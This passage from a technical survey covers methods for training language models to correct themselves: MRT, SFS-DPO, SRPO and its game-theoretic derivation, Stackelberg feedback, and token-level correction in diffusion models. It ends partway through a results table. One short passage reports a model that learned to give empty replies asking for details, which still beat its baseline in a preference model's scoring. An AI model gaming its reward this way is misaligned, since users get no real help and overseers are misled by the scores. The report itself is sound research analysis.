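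Qu and colleagues tested this method, called MRT, on two models with 1.5 billion parameters each. On five mathematics benchmarks, the first model's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 55.0% with GRPO and to 55.9% with MRT. The second model's rose from 44.9% to 46.0% with GRPO and to 47.1% with MRT. They correctly describe MRT's gain as two to three times GRPO's, but the difference is only about one percentage point. MRT also needed roughly a third fewer tokens than GRPO to reach the same accuracy. A simple length penalty, by contrast, lowered the first model's accuracy to 50.8%.

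Both methods trained on the same problems, so extra data can't explain the difference. But MRT also samples differently, starting from partial traces. These scores don't show whether the model got better at fixing mistakes or just stopped sooner after a right answer.

### Preferring a corrected step to the next mistake

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* brings the objective down to single steps and uses comparisons between two continuations in place of a reward. Its method, SFS-DPO, first trains a model to prefer right steps to wrong ones. It then presents a partial solution $h$ that ends in a wrong step. The preferred continuation $c^+$ flags the mistake and gives the right step, while the rejected one, $s^-$, carries on from the mistake. The loss is

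$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c^+\mid h)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^-\mid h)}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. It falls as training makes the correction more probable, relative to the reference policy, than the continued mistake.

In this second stage, every partial solution ends in a mistake, and every preferred continuation opens with a phrase that flags it. A model can therefore lower the loss by using such phrases more often after any step, right or wrong. The method relies on the model learning to distinguish right steps from wrong ones, but no pair in the second stage penalises flagging a correct step. The mistakes also come from an existing dataset, so they may differ from the ones the model makes itself.

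Across seven models, SFS-DPO scored 0.1 to 2.3 points higher on average than the first stage alone. It also trained for four more epochs, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of the correction pairs from that of the extra training. A variant that included GPT-4o's explanations of each mistake matched SFS-DPO's average or beat it by up to 0.7 points on six models, and scored slightly lower on the seventh. The gains were smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. The paper suggests that these newer models corrected themselves more often even before the training.

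## Preference optimisation as a game between answering and improving

Rewarding correct answers requires a way to check them, which doesn't exist for a summary or a chat reply. Developers instead use preference datasets, which contain thousands of pairs of responses. For each pair, a person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) uses these pairs to train a model both to write a response and to improve one it is shown. Its method, SRPO, treats the two tasks as opposing sides of a game.

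### The objective and its solution

Let $p(y'\succ y\mid x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $y'$ to $y$ as a response to the prompt $x$. A drafting policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ writes a first response. A self-improvement policy $\pi_\dagger(y'\mid y,x)$ reads that response and writes another. The objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\pi_\dagger}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_\dagger}\big[p(y'\succ y\mid x)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\dagger\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

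The self-improvement policy is trained to write something people prefer to the draft, and the drafting policy is trained to leave little room for improvement. The last KL penalty has a plus sign because the drafting policy minimises the objective.

For a given draft $y$, the inner problem is ordinary reward maximisation with a KL penalty, where the reward is $p(y'\succ y\mid x)$. The solution therefore has the familiar form:

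$$\pi_\dagger^*(y'\mid y,x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid y,x)\,e^{p(y'\succ y\mid x)/\beta}}{Z(y,x)}$$

The best value the self-improvement policy can reach on this draft is $\beta\log Z(y,x)$. The normaliser $Z(y,x)$ is large when the reference policy often writes things that people prefer to $y$, so it measures how improvable the draft is. Substituting this value leaves the drafting policy with

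$$\min_\pi\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log Z(y,x)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(y,x)\,C(x)}$$

where $C(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The best drafting policy is the reference policy with each response's probability divided by how improvable that response is.

The inner solution doesn't depend on $\pi$. It gives the best revision of every possible draft, including drafts that a good drafting policy would never write. That is an advantage over rewarding two attempts, where a model that answers every training problem correctly gets no guidance on what to do with a wrong draft.

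### From the game to a loss on preference pairs

Nobody can compute $Z$ or $C$, because they are sums over all possible responses. Choi and colleagues eliminate them. Write $D(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for how much more likely training has made a draft, and $R(y'\mid y)=\log\frac{\pi_\dagger(y'\mid y,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid y,x)}$ for the same quantity for a revision. Taking logarithms of the two solutions and combining them gives

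$$p(y'\succ y\mid x)=\beta\big[R(y'\mid y)-D(y)-\log C(x)\big]$$

The same equation holds with $y$ and $y'$ swapped. Subtracting one from the other removes $C$, and the two preference probabilities sum to one, so

$$2p(y'\succ y\mid x)-1=\beta\big[R(y'\mid y)+D(y')-R(y\mid y')-D(y)\big]$$

Every term on the right is now something a network can compute. A dataset contains a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, not a probability, but under a squared error the best prediction of a yes-or-no label is its probability. The loss is therefore

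$$L_{\text{joint}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,[R(y_w\mid y_l)+D(y_w)-R(y_l\mid y_w)-D(y_l)]-1\big)^2\Big]$$

(The 2025 version of the paper prints the general formula with the signs of the two $D$ terms reversed, but the loss for training has them right.)

A second loss comes from the convention that a response ties with itself, $p(y\succ y\mid x)=\tfrac12$. Subtracting that case from the inner solution gives $p(y'\succ y\mid x)-\tfrac12=\beta[R(y'\mid y)-R(y\mid y)]$, and the loss on a pair is

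$$L_\dagger=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\tfrac12-\beta[R(y_w\mid y_l)-R(y_l\mid y_l)]\big)^2+\big(\tfrac12-\beta[R(y_w\mid y_w)-R(y_l\mid y_w)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term trains the model to write the winner instead of repeating the loser when it sees the loser. The second trains it to repeat the winner instead of writing the loser when it sees the winner. Each pair therefore trains the model both to fix a response, which corresponds to CS, and to keep one, which corresponds to CL. Supervised datasets with only wrong drafts don't train it to keep a response.

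The full loss is $(1-\alpha)L_{\text{joint}}+\alpha L_\dagger$. The same network is the drafting policy when its input is the prompt alone, and the self-improvement policy when the input also contains an earlier response. Training needs no reward model and no fresh samples.

Choi and colleagues' theorem states that any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 will do. The game's solution does minimise the loss at every $\alpha$, but a short calculation shows that at both ends it isn't the only minimiser. At $\alpha=1$ the drafting policy doesn't appear in the loss at all. At $\alpha=0$ the loss leaves the drafting policy free. Take any $\pi$ that gives every response some probability, and for every $y'$ other than $y$ set

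$$\pi_\dagger(y'\mid y,x)=c\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid y,x)\,e^{p(y'\succ y\mid x)/\beta}\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

with $c$ small enough that these probabilities sum to less than one. Give the remainder to copying the draft. This fits every pair exactly, whatever $\pi$ was. Any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1 closes the gap, because $L_\dagger$ then fixes the self-improvement policy, including how often it copies, and $L_{\text{joint}}$ fixes the drafting policy.

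### An example with three responses

Choi and colleagues illustrate the method with one prompt and three responses. Each entry below is the probability that people prefer the row's response to the column's.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The third response beats both others, so it is the natural winner. With $\beta=1$ and uniform reference policies, the normaliser for the first response is

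$$Z=\tfrac13\big(e^{0.5}+e^{0.01}+e^{0.7}\big)=1.558$$

It is 2.152 for the second response and 1.428 for the third. Dividing each reciprocal by the sum of all three gives drafting probabilities of 0.355, 0.257 and 0.388, so the third response has the highest probability.

The comparison is with two established methods that train on the same kind of pairs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) assumes that each response has a hidden score and that preferences depend only on differences between scores, through a logistic curve. This is the Bradley-Terry model. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) drops that assumption and favours responses that win often against the *behaviour policy* $\mu$, the model that wrote the responses in the dataset:

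$$\pi_{\text{IPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

Suppose the second response makes up 70% of the dataset and each of the others makes up 15%. The first response almost always beats the second, so comparing it with responses from this dataset makes it look better than it is.

| Exact solution | First | Second | Third |
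|---|---|---|---|
| SRPO, either dataset | 0.355 | 0.257 | 0.388 |
| IPO, even dataset | 0.362 | 0.257 | 0.382 |
| IPO, skewed dataset | 0.392 | 0.256 | 0.352 |

When Choi and colleagues trained all three methods on 10,000 sampled pairs, DPO and IPO switched to the first response on the skewed data, while SRPO stayed with the third. But the experiments used $\alpha=0$ for simplicity, and at that setting the loss doesn't determine the drafting policy. Something else, such as the starting point of training, must have determined which solution training reached.

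The example also depends on preferences that violate the Bradley-Terry model. The third response beats the first, yet the first beats the second by a much wider margin than the third does. If the Bradley-Terry model held, DPO's solution wouldn't depend on the behaviour policy. IPO's probabilities would shift a little with the behaviour policy, but with a uniform reference policy their order would never change.

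### What independence from the data requires

SRPO's loss weights each pair by how often the behaviour policy $\mu$ produces it, even though $\mu$ doesn't appear in the solution. These weights stop mattering only if the trained network fits every pair exactly, which requires data that cover every relevant pair, exact preference probabilities, and a network that can represent the solution.

With finite data, the first two conditions easily fail. Among 100 pairs from the skewed dataset, only four or five would compare the first response with the third. If there are five, the first response has a 16% chance of winning at least three, and SRPO then ranks it first even if every other preference is estimated perfectly. With 10,000 pairs, there would be about 450 such comparisons and the risk would be negligible. But language is much closer to the 100-pair case. Each pair of responses usually occurs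 once, with one label, so the network has to estimate the preference probability from similar pairs, and the behaviour policy determines which ones are in the data.

The third condition fails in a revealing way if the network ignores the draft. Then $R(y'\mid y)=D(y')$, and the joint loss becomes

$$\big(2\beta\,[D(y_w)-D(y_l)]-1\big)^2$$

which is IPO's loss multiplied by a constant. SRPO's robustness therefore rests entirely on the network making proper use of the draft. A network that doesn't will pick the first response on the skewed data, as IPO does.

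Even SRPO's exact solution depends on the reference policy, which the developer has to choose. The normaliser $Z(y,x)$ averages over the responses that the reference policy would write as revisions. If that policy writes the second response 70% of the time and the others 15% each, while the reference for drafts stays uniform, SRPO's drafting probabilities become 0.384, 0.258 and 0.358. The first response is again the most likely, for the same reason as under IPO. With weaker regularisation ($\beta=0.25$), the third response is the most likely again. SRPO is therefore not completely robust, since it replaces dependence on the behaviour policy with dependence on the reference policy. This is still an improvement, because a developer can choose the reference policy but often can't choose who wrote the dataset.

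*InSPO* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2025) also treats dependence on the reference policy as a defect. It defines the ideal policy as one that, given a rival response, produces the best reply to it, with no KL penalty in the objective. It shows that this policy depends on neither the reference policy nor the way preferences are converted into scores. The paper's practical method restores the penalty, so it loses some of that invariance.

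### Whether one good revision justifies five

SRPO trains a model to make a single improvement. At inference, Choi and colleagues feed each revision back in and ask for another, up to six times. The inner solution partly supports this because it is the best reply to any draft, whatever its source. But each revision is only meant to beat the response just before it.

The three-response example shows that revision can make responses worse even at the exact optimum. At $\beta=0.1$, the drafting policy writes the third response, the best one, 86.7% of the time. This falls to 82.3% after one revision and settles near 79% with more. The share of the second response, the worst one, rises from 0.7% to 5.9% after one revision. The self-improvement policy repairs poor drafts well, replacing the second response with a better one 99% of the time. But it should always repeat the third response, and the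 penalty for straying from a uniform reference policy limits the probability of doing so to 82%. As in the two-state model, revision has its own limit, and the drafts start above it. If the drafts were uniformly random, one revision would raise the share of the third response from 33% to 59%.

A reference policy that tends to repeat good drafts would do less damage. Still, the example points to a tension in the objective. The drafting policy is trained to write responses that can't be improved, so the better it does this, the less revision can improve them. If there is no KL penalty and one response beats all others, the solution is to write that response and then copy it. On its own drafts, such a model behaves exactly like one with behaviour collapse, though it would still repair a bad draft from another source.

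When preferences are cyclic, however, repeated revision can make a response worse. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, work through the classic case, in which three equal groups of annotators rank three responses as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no response is best. A self-improvement policy that always replaces a response with the one most people prefer to it turns A into C, C into B and B into A. Two thirds of people approve of each revision, but three revisions of A lead back to A, and five end at B, which two thirds of people like less than A.

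Cycling through the responses can still help if one user sees them all and picks a favourite. Starting from a random response, the user finds their favourite within two responses 67% of the time and always within three. With independent random draws, the figures are 56% and 70%. The benefit comes from showing the user different options, and the last response is no better than the first.

In theory, reading the draft also matters most when preferences form cycles. Choi and colleagues criticise the two-attempt objective of Kumar and colleagues because a model can ignore its draft and write the best answer it can. But Li and colleagues prove that seeing the rival response adds nothing if the preference score is one response's value minus the other's, as it can be under the Bradley-Terry model. The best revision is then the same for every draft, so SRPO has this weakness too, much as supervised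 learning on randomly paired corrections does.

### Results on summaries and chat

Choi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, on about 93,000 preference pairs for summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. GPT-4 compared the model's summary with the human-written one for 1,024 articles. After five revisions, GPT-4 chose SRPO's summary over the human-written one 90% of the time, about 15 percentage points more often than it chose DPO's.

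Most of that lead existed before any revision. The 2025 conference version of *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* gives it at each stage:

| Revisions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRPO's lead over DPO (points) | 10.5 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 15.2 | 14.9 |

So revision added under five points, at the cost of five extra responses. Nobody compared this with choosing the best of six fresh summaries.

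The test also doesn't address the theory's claim. The derivation shows that, for a given prompt, the solution doesn't depend on which model wrote the responses in the data. XSum instead changes the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, and the theory doesn't cover generalisation to new prompts. A direct test would train on the same prompts with responses from different models.

The baselines had several disadvantages. The revision prompt repeated the request for a summary and included the earlier one as an "example summary", without asking for an improvement. Only SRPO had trained on this format. In the three published examples, DPO's revisions copied its drafts word for word. DPO also ran with settings from an earlier paper. In one of the published examples, the article was about a council clearing personal items from graves in Wales, but DPO and IPO both summarised a court case about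 speeding points. Two models are unlikely to invent the same wrong story, so either the table mixes up two articles or these models received the wrong one. If the models often received the wrong article, the baselines' win rates are too low.

The second experiment was better controlled. Choi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 64,000 general chat comparisons and tuned every method's settings. They tested the models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. After one revision, SRPO won 56% of comparisons with Meta's chat version of the same model, about 6 points more than DPO or IPO. Its lead without revision was about 4 points. Further revisions lowered the win rate.

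They also compared the trained models directly. RPO and SimPO are variants of DPO.

| SRPO's win rate (%) against | DPO | IPO | RPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 53.7 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 63.1 |
| Both sides after one revision | 67.5 | 57.5 | 58.3 | 74.9 |

With 500 prompts, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so SRPO's first answers were roughly level with those of DPO, IPO and RPO. The second row shows that SRPO is much better at revising than methods that weren't trained to revise, as expected from its objective. That row doesn't compare SRPO's revisions with the other methods' first answers, which may well have been better than those methods' revisions.

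Another problem is that the game seems to contribute rather little to the practical benefit. In an ablation on the summarisation task, training with $L_\dagger$ alone came close to the best result, while training with $L_{\text{joint}}$ alone fell well short, even though $L_{\text{joint}}$ is the only part that contains the drafting policy. Most of the benefit seems to come from teaching one network to revise, which also improves its drafts because drafting and revising share weights.

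Cohere, where most of SRPO's inventors worked, also used the method to train a commercial model with 111 billion parameters, described in *Command A* (2025). The developers tried SRPO, DPO, IPO and an older method, SLiC, for teaching the model to follow instructions. They chose SRPO because it did best across their evaluations, though the report gives no figures for the comparison. They used SRPO again in the final polishing stage, but chose IPO for the version specialised in safety. The finished model also went through merging and online reinforcement learning, so its overall quality is weak evidence about SRPO. Cohere says each successive refinement improves the output, but this didn't happen on Arena-Hard.

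Both Command A's polishing stage and the Arena-Hard experiment averaged log-probabilities over the length of the response, to stop length from distorting the loss. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response, so it doesn't directly cover the averaged version.

### The same game played online

The work of Pásztor and colleagues comes closest to an independent test of the idea. Their objective is the same game, except that each player can have its own penalty strength. They call the drafting policy the Leader and the self-improvement policy the Follower, after the economist Stackelberg's model of firms that move in turn. One network writes a draft and a revision, a preference model compares them, and training updates both drafting and revising, with more weight on the revision. They don't convert the game into a loss on stored pairs.

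The main competing method is Nash-MD-PG, which solves a game between two policies that answer without seeing each other's response. The percentages below are the preference model's scores for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes.

| Model size | Draft against Nash-MD-PG | Revision against Nash-MD-PG | Revision against own draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 50.3 | 59.4 | 60.5 |
| 1.5B | 37.7 | 51.1 | 68.7 |
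| 3B | 36.2 | 49.3 | 68.8 |

Revision clearly beat the draft at every size. The skill also transferred, since the smallest model's revisions beat first answers from the other methods 60–80% of the time. Models without this training mostly failed to improve on their own answers. But at the two larger sizes the drafts were worse than the rival's, and revision only made up the difference. Two responses from this method were about as good as one from Nash-MD-PG. (The largest model's drafts were still improving when training stopped.)

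Repeated revision improved the score little. Pásztor and colleagues gave the smallest trained model and the untrained one the same number of attempts and scored each on its best attempt. The trained model scored 73.8% with one attempt, 77.3% with two, and 76.5% with five.

Among 20 responses to each prompt, the preference model's choices contained at least one cycle for 57% of prompts. Cycles are probably less common in human preferences. The preference model was a majority vote among five scorers for qualities such as helpfulness and brevity, and these scorers agreed with human ratings only 59–78% of the time, so some of the cycles must be noise.

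Their largest experiment gives the best reason to distrust model-judged win rates. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges the responses, and on IFEval, where a program checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit. Revision raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 35.0% to 44.6% but lowered accuracy on IFEval from 71.7% to 61.9%. Before this training, revision already lowered the model's IFEval accuracy by nearly 8 points, so the training didn't cause most of the drop, but it didn't fix it either.

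A preference model can also reward useless replies. In one run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Pásztor and colleagues weighted drafts and revisions equally, and the model learned to answer every prompt with a short, empty reply asking for more details. Its drafts and revisions still both beat the original model about 85% of the time, the highest scores in that comparison.

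## Learning which tokens are wrong in diffusion language models

A diffusion language model can replace a word in the middle of its answer and leave the rest alone, whereas a model that writes from left to right would have to write part of the answer again. A self-correction objective for a diffusion model can therefore judge single tokens instead of whole drafts.

### How filling several blanks at once creates errors

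A *masked diffusion model* starts from a row of blanks, called masks, and fills them over multiple steps, in any order and usually several at a time. To train one, developers take a text $x$, mask a random share of its tokens to get $z$, and have the network predict the masked tokens. The best possible prediction for position $i$ is the true probability $p(x^i=v\mid z)$ of each token $v$. A standard model never revisits a position once it has filled it, and it isn't trained to do so, because the visible tokens in $z$ are always correct.

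Suppose a language has only two equally common texts, "New York" and "Los Angeles". Given two masks, a perfect model predicts "New" or "Los" for the first word and "York" or "Angeles" for the second, with probability 1/2 each. If it fills both in the same step, it draws them independently, so it writes "New Angeles" a quarter of the time and "Los York" another quarter. More training doesn't help, because each separate prediction is already exact. Filling one word at a time avoids these errors but takes twice as many steps.

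A sampler can repair such errors by *remasking*, which means hiding some of the filled tokens and predicting them again, but it is hard to choose which ones to hide. ReMDM, which needs no training, picks them at random. A variant picks the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability when it filled them, but these probabilities aren't updated as the model fills in other tokens.

### Per-token quality and how PRISM learns it

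Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*, instead train the model to score every visible token, and then remask the ones with the lowest scores. Their method, PRISM, adds a small output layer to an existing masked diffusion model. For a partly written text $y$, they define the *per-token quality* at position $i$ as

$$g_\star^i(y)=p(x^i=y^i\mid y\oplus m_i)$$

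where $y\oplus m_i$ is $y$ with only that token masked. In "New Angeles", both words have a quality of 0, because "Angeles" never follows "New" and "New" never precedes "Angeles". Remasking either word and filling it again gives a valid phrase.

The original model could estimate this quality by masking each token in turn, but it would need a separate pass for every token. Training a scorer to copy those estimates would also copy the model's mistakes. PRISM learns the scores from real text instead, and computes them all in the same pass that fills the blanks. Each training example takes three steps:

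1. Mask some tokens of a real text $x$ to get $z$.
2. Choose a masked position $i$ and let the model fill it with a token $y^i\sim f^i(\cdot\mid z)$, which gives $y$.
3. Label the token 1 if it matches the original ($y^i=x^i$) and 0 if it doesn't, and train the score $g^i(y)$ to predict the label.

The loss is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\Big[-b\log g^i(y)-(1-b)\log\big(1-g^i(y)\big)\Big],\qquad b=\mathbb 1[x^i=y^i]$$

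Kim and colleagues also keep the ordinary training loss as a second term so the model doesn't get worse at filling in blanks. Training needs no reward and no complete generated text.

### Why the best score is the stated probability

The proof fixes a text $y$ and a position $i$ and finds the best score for that case. Only one token was filled, so masking it again recovers $z$ exactly: $z=y\oplus m_i$. The true token $x^i$ then has the distribution $p(x^i=\cdot\mid z)$, and the label is 1 with probability

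$$q=p(x^i=y^i\mid y\oplus m_i)$$

The expected loss is $-q\log g-(1-q)\log(1-g)$. Its derivative is zero at $g=q$, which is the per-token quality.

The step from the masked text $z$ to the label requires the sampled token to be independent of the true text, given $z$. PRISM meets this condition because $z$ is the model's only input when it fills the blank. The choice of position must not depend on the hidden text either. If a developer trained only on positions the model had filled wrongly, every label would be 0, so the best score for every token would also be 0.

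The scorer can learn the right scores even if the model that fills the blank is poor. Suppose the true word after "New" is always "York", but the model writes "Angeles" 10% of the time. The label for "Angeles" is always 0, so the best score is also 0, whereas a scorer that copied the model's estimate would learn 0.1. The model's error rate affects only how often "New Angeles" appears in training.

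That last point limits the result, though. The loss determines the score only for texts that training produces. A perfect model that fills one word at a time never writes "New Angeles", so the score for that phrase could be anything. Yet the same model writes it a quarter of the time when it fills both words together. (The guarantee also assumes unlimited data. With a small training set, a model may fill the blanks from memory, so its labels look better than they would on new text.)

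### What changes when the model fills two tokens

Kim and colleagues let the model fill $k$ tokens at once and score all of them to get more examples from each pass. They used $k=4$ for Sudoku, 32 for ordinary text and 8 for code, so the simple version of the proof covers none of their main experiments.

Suppose both words are masked in the two-phrase language and the model fills in "New Angeles". The model chose these words without any information about the true text, which is still "Los Angeles" with probability 1/2. The label for "Angeles" is therefore 1 half the time, and its best score is 1/2 instead of 0. The words in the valid phrase "New York" also get 1/2, for the same reason. If every training example masks and fills both words, the scores can't distinguish a valid phrase from an invalid one.

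An appendix to the paper covers this case correctly. It proves that the best score is

$$g^i(y)=\mathbb E_{S}\big[p(x^i=y^i\mid y\oplus m_S)\big]$$

where $S$ is the set of positions that the model filled, and the average runs over the sets that could have produced $y$. The independence condition is the same as before, but the score now depends on the model and on how developers choose the positions. Kim and colleagues say that this average still captures the intended idea of quality. The example shows that it can lose exactly the information that correction needs.

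Mixing the two kinds of example restores some of it. Suppose the model fills one word in half the examples and both words in the other half, and is wrong 10% of the time when it fills one. The best score is 0.42 for "Angeles" in "New Angeles" and 0.82 for "York" in "New York". These scores no longer equal the stated probabilities, but they rank the phrases correctly. As the model's error rate falls to zero, the score for "Angeles" rises to 1/2, because the only remaining examples of "New Angeles" are those where the model filled both words.

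Long texts are more like this mixture. If the model fills 32 random positions out of 1,024, then when it fills one word of a pair, it also fills the other only about 3% of the time. Nearly all the visible pairs are therefore correct pairs from real text, and their scores stay close to 1.

Kim and colleagues compared values of $k$ from 4 to 32 on ordinary text, keeping the total number of filled tokens the same, and found that smaller values gave better text. They think this is because a large $k$ produces corrupted texts that rarely occur when the model is used. The change in the target is another possible cause. Their main experiment on text still used $k=32$, but it filled the positions where the model was most confident, which probably separates related words less often than choosing positions at random would.

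### Random errors and the model's own errors

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Settle Too Early*, train a similar score on errors that are easier to make. Their model, RemeDi, sees texts in which some tokens are masked and others replaced at random. It learns to give 1 to an original token and 0 to a replacement. (For a masked position, the target is the probability that the model gives to the true token, so the score estimates how likely the model is to fill the blank correctly.)

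The best score for a visible token is the probability that nobody replaced it, which is quite different from per-token quality. Let $p$ be the token's quality, $\rho$ the share of visible tokens replaced and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. If the rest of the text is right, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,p}{(1-\rho)\,p+\rho\,(1-p)/(V-1)}$$

With $\rho=0.1$ and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token with a quality of only 0.001 scores 0.999. A random replacement rarely fits even slightly, so any token that is at all plausible looks original. This avoids flagging unusual but valid words, but it also misses the plausible mistakes that models tend to make.

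*BackPlay* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains on the model's own errors, placed in a context that can expose them. Liu and colleagues mask a text heavily, let the model fill some of the blanks, and then put these tokens into a version of the same text with more of the true words visible. In the two-phrase language, the model might fill the second word with "Angeles" before seeing the first, and the fuller version then shows that the first word is "New". Even a perfect model produces this error, so the method avoids the gap in PRISM's one-token training. Liu and colleagues train only the scoring layer and leave the model unchanged. In their tests on a one-billion-parameter model, training both together made the model worse at writing.

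The next table shows each objective applied to the two-phrase language. For RemeDi, the vocabulary is the four words, and for BackPlay, the model fills in one word per example.

| Objective | Best score for each word in "New York" | Best score for each word in "New Angeles" |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, one word filled | 1 | 0, if training produces the phrase |
| PRISM, both words filled | 1/2 | 1/2 |
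| RemeDi | nearly 1 | 1/2 |
| BackPlay | 1 | 1/2 |

RemeDi and BackPlay give each word of the bad phrase 1/2 because either word could be the wrong one. PRISM with one word filled gives each word 0 because it assumes all the other words are right. Either value works for choosing what to remask.

### Predicting the right token instead of a score

A model can also learn what a visible token should have been, without a separate score. In *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion*, von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text with both masks and random replacements. The model, GIDD, learns to predict the original token at every position, including visible ones. After generating a full text, it proposes new tokens, makes the change to which it assigns the highest probability, and repeats until nothing changes. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction*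 (2026) reworks the method so that developers can set the rates of masking and random replacement separately.

Models trained with random replacements improved their text when they corrected it. Its *generative perplexity*, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, improved by up to 55%. A model trained almost entirely on masks changed just as many tokens with little or no benefit. But the replacements made the basic task harder. When up to 20% of tokens were random, perplexity on human writing, which measures how poorly the model itself predicts that writing, rose from 23.05 to 24.38.

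*Learn from Your Mistakes* (Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random tokens with the model's own output. In its method, ProSeCo, the model fills every blank in a masked text at once with the most probable token for each. It then takes this complete draft as input and learns to predict the original token at every position. During generation, it alternates between filling blanks and correcting everything written so far. Each correction step still predicts every position separately, so it can turn one mismatch into another, such as "New Angeles" into "Los York".

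They fine-tuned the same open model, LLaDA 8B, in three ways on the same data, so this is the cleanest comparison of random errors with a model's own errors. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks only | 58.5 | 56.9 | 88.9 | 46.6 |
| Masks and random tokens | 64.0 | 56.9 | 89.0 | 48.5 |
| ProSeCo, without correction steps | 69.5 | 57.4 | 91.4 | 52.0 |
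| ProSeCo, with many correction steps | 72.6 | 69.3 | 92.2 | 55.1 |

The model's own errors were the better training data on every benchmark, as the earlier evidence on supervised corrections would suggest. On HumanEval, 11 of the 14 points gained came when the model filled the blanks in the ordinary way, without correction steps, whereas on MBPP nearly all of the gain came from the correction steps. ProSeCo needs two passes per training step, but training the masks-only model for twice as long did not close the gap.

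*Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (Kornhardt, Chemseddine and colleagues, 2026) combines a prediction with a learned confidence $c$. At each step, the model writes its predicted token with probability $c$; otherwise, it leaves the position blank or erases the token there. The model trains on texts altered by its own previous step. Another output estimates how much of the puzzle is correct, and this estimate is used to determine when to stop.

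This confidence isn't the probability that the token is right. If ten tokens are equally likely at a position, minimising the published loss gives a confidence of about 0.35, although each has only a 10% chance of being right. Kornhardt and colleagues say the result is no longer a generative model in the probabilistic sense, except where each puzzle has a single solution. They designed the method for such puzzles.

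### Results on Sudoku, text and code

Sudoku suits these methods because each cell has one right answer, which the other cells determine. Kim and colleagues trained a 29-million-parameter model on 48,000 puzzles for about 530 passes through the data, then fine-tuned it with PRISM. Within a few more passes, it solved more puzzles than the same model with random remasking or no remasking. On one published board with three wrong digits, the wrong cells got low scores and nearly all the others scored about 0.99.

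Kornhardt and colleagues used harder puzzles, many of which need guessing and backtracking. Their model solved 95.2% of them when it combined ten attempts. A standard diffusion model solved 31.6%, or 68.8% when it filled in its most confident predictions first. With random remasking, the standard model solved 51.3%. Accuracy rose only slightly with the number of attempts, so combining them doesn't account for most of the improvement.

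For ordinary text, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 170 million parameters on 164 million tokens, about 1/1,600 of the data the model had already been trained on. The table gives results after 128 and 1,024 steps. Entropy measures the variety of tokens in a text. The last two rows come from Schiff and colleagues, who trained ProSeCo from scratch.

| | MAUVE, 128 steps | MAUVE, 1,024 steps | Generative perplexity, 1,024 steps | Entropy, 1,024 steps |
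|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remasking | 0.015 | 0.042 | 51.3 | 5.46 |
| Random remasking (ReMDM) | 0.057 | 0.403 | 28.6 | 5.38 |
| PRISM | 0.278 | 0.510 | 20.2 | 5.25 |
| ProSeCo | 0.295 | 0.604 | 10.9 | 5.22 |
| Human text | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14.8 | 5.44 |

PRISM's advantage over random remasking is largest with few steps, when the model fills many tokens at once and makes the most errors like "New Angeles". However, perplexity can overstate quality. ProSeCo's text has lower perplexity and less variety than human writing, so part of its apparent fluency is probably blandness.

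For code, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA 8B on about 100,000 Python problems and tested four ways of generating programs.

| | HumanEval, 256 steps | HumanEval, 1,024 steps | MBPP, 256 steps | MBPP, 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remasking | 25.6 | 36.6 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
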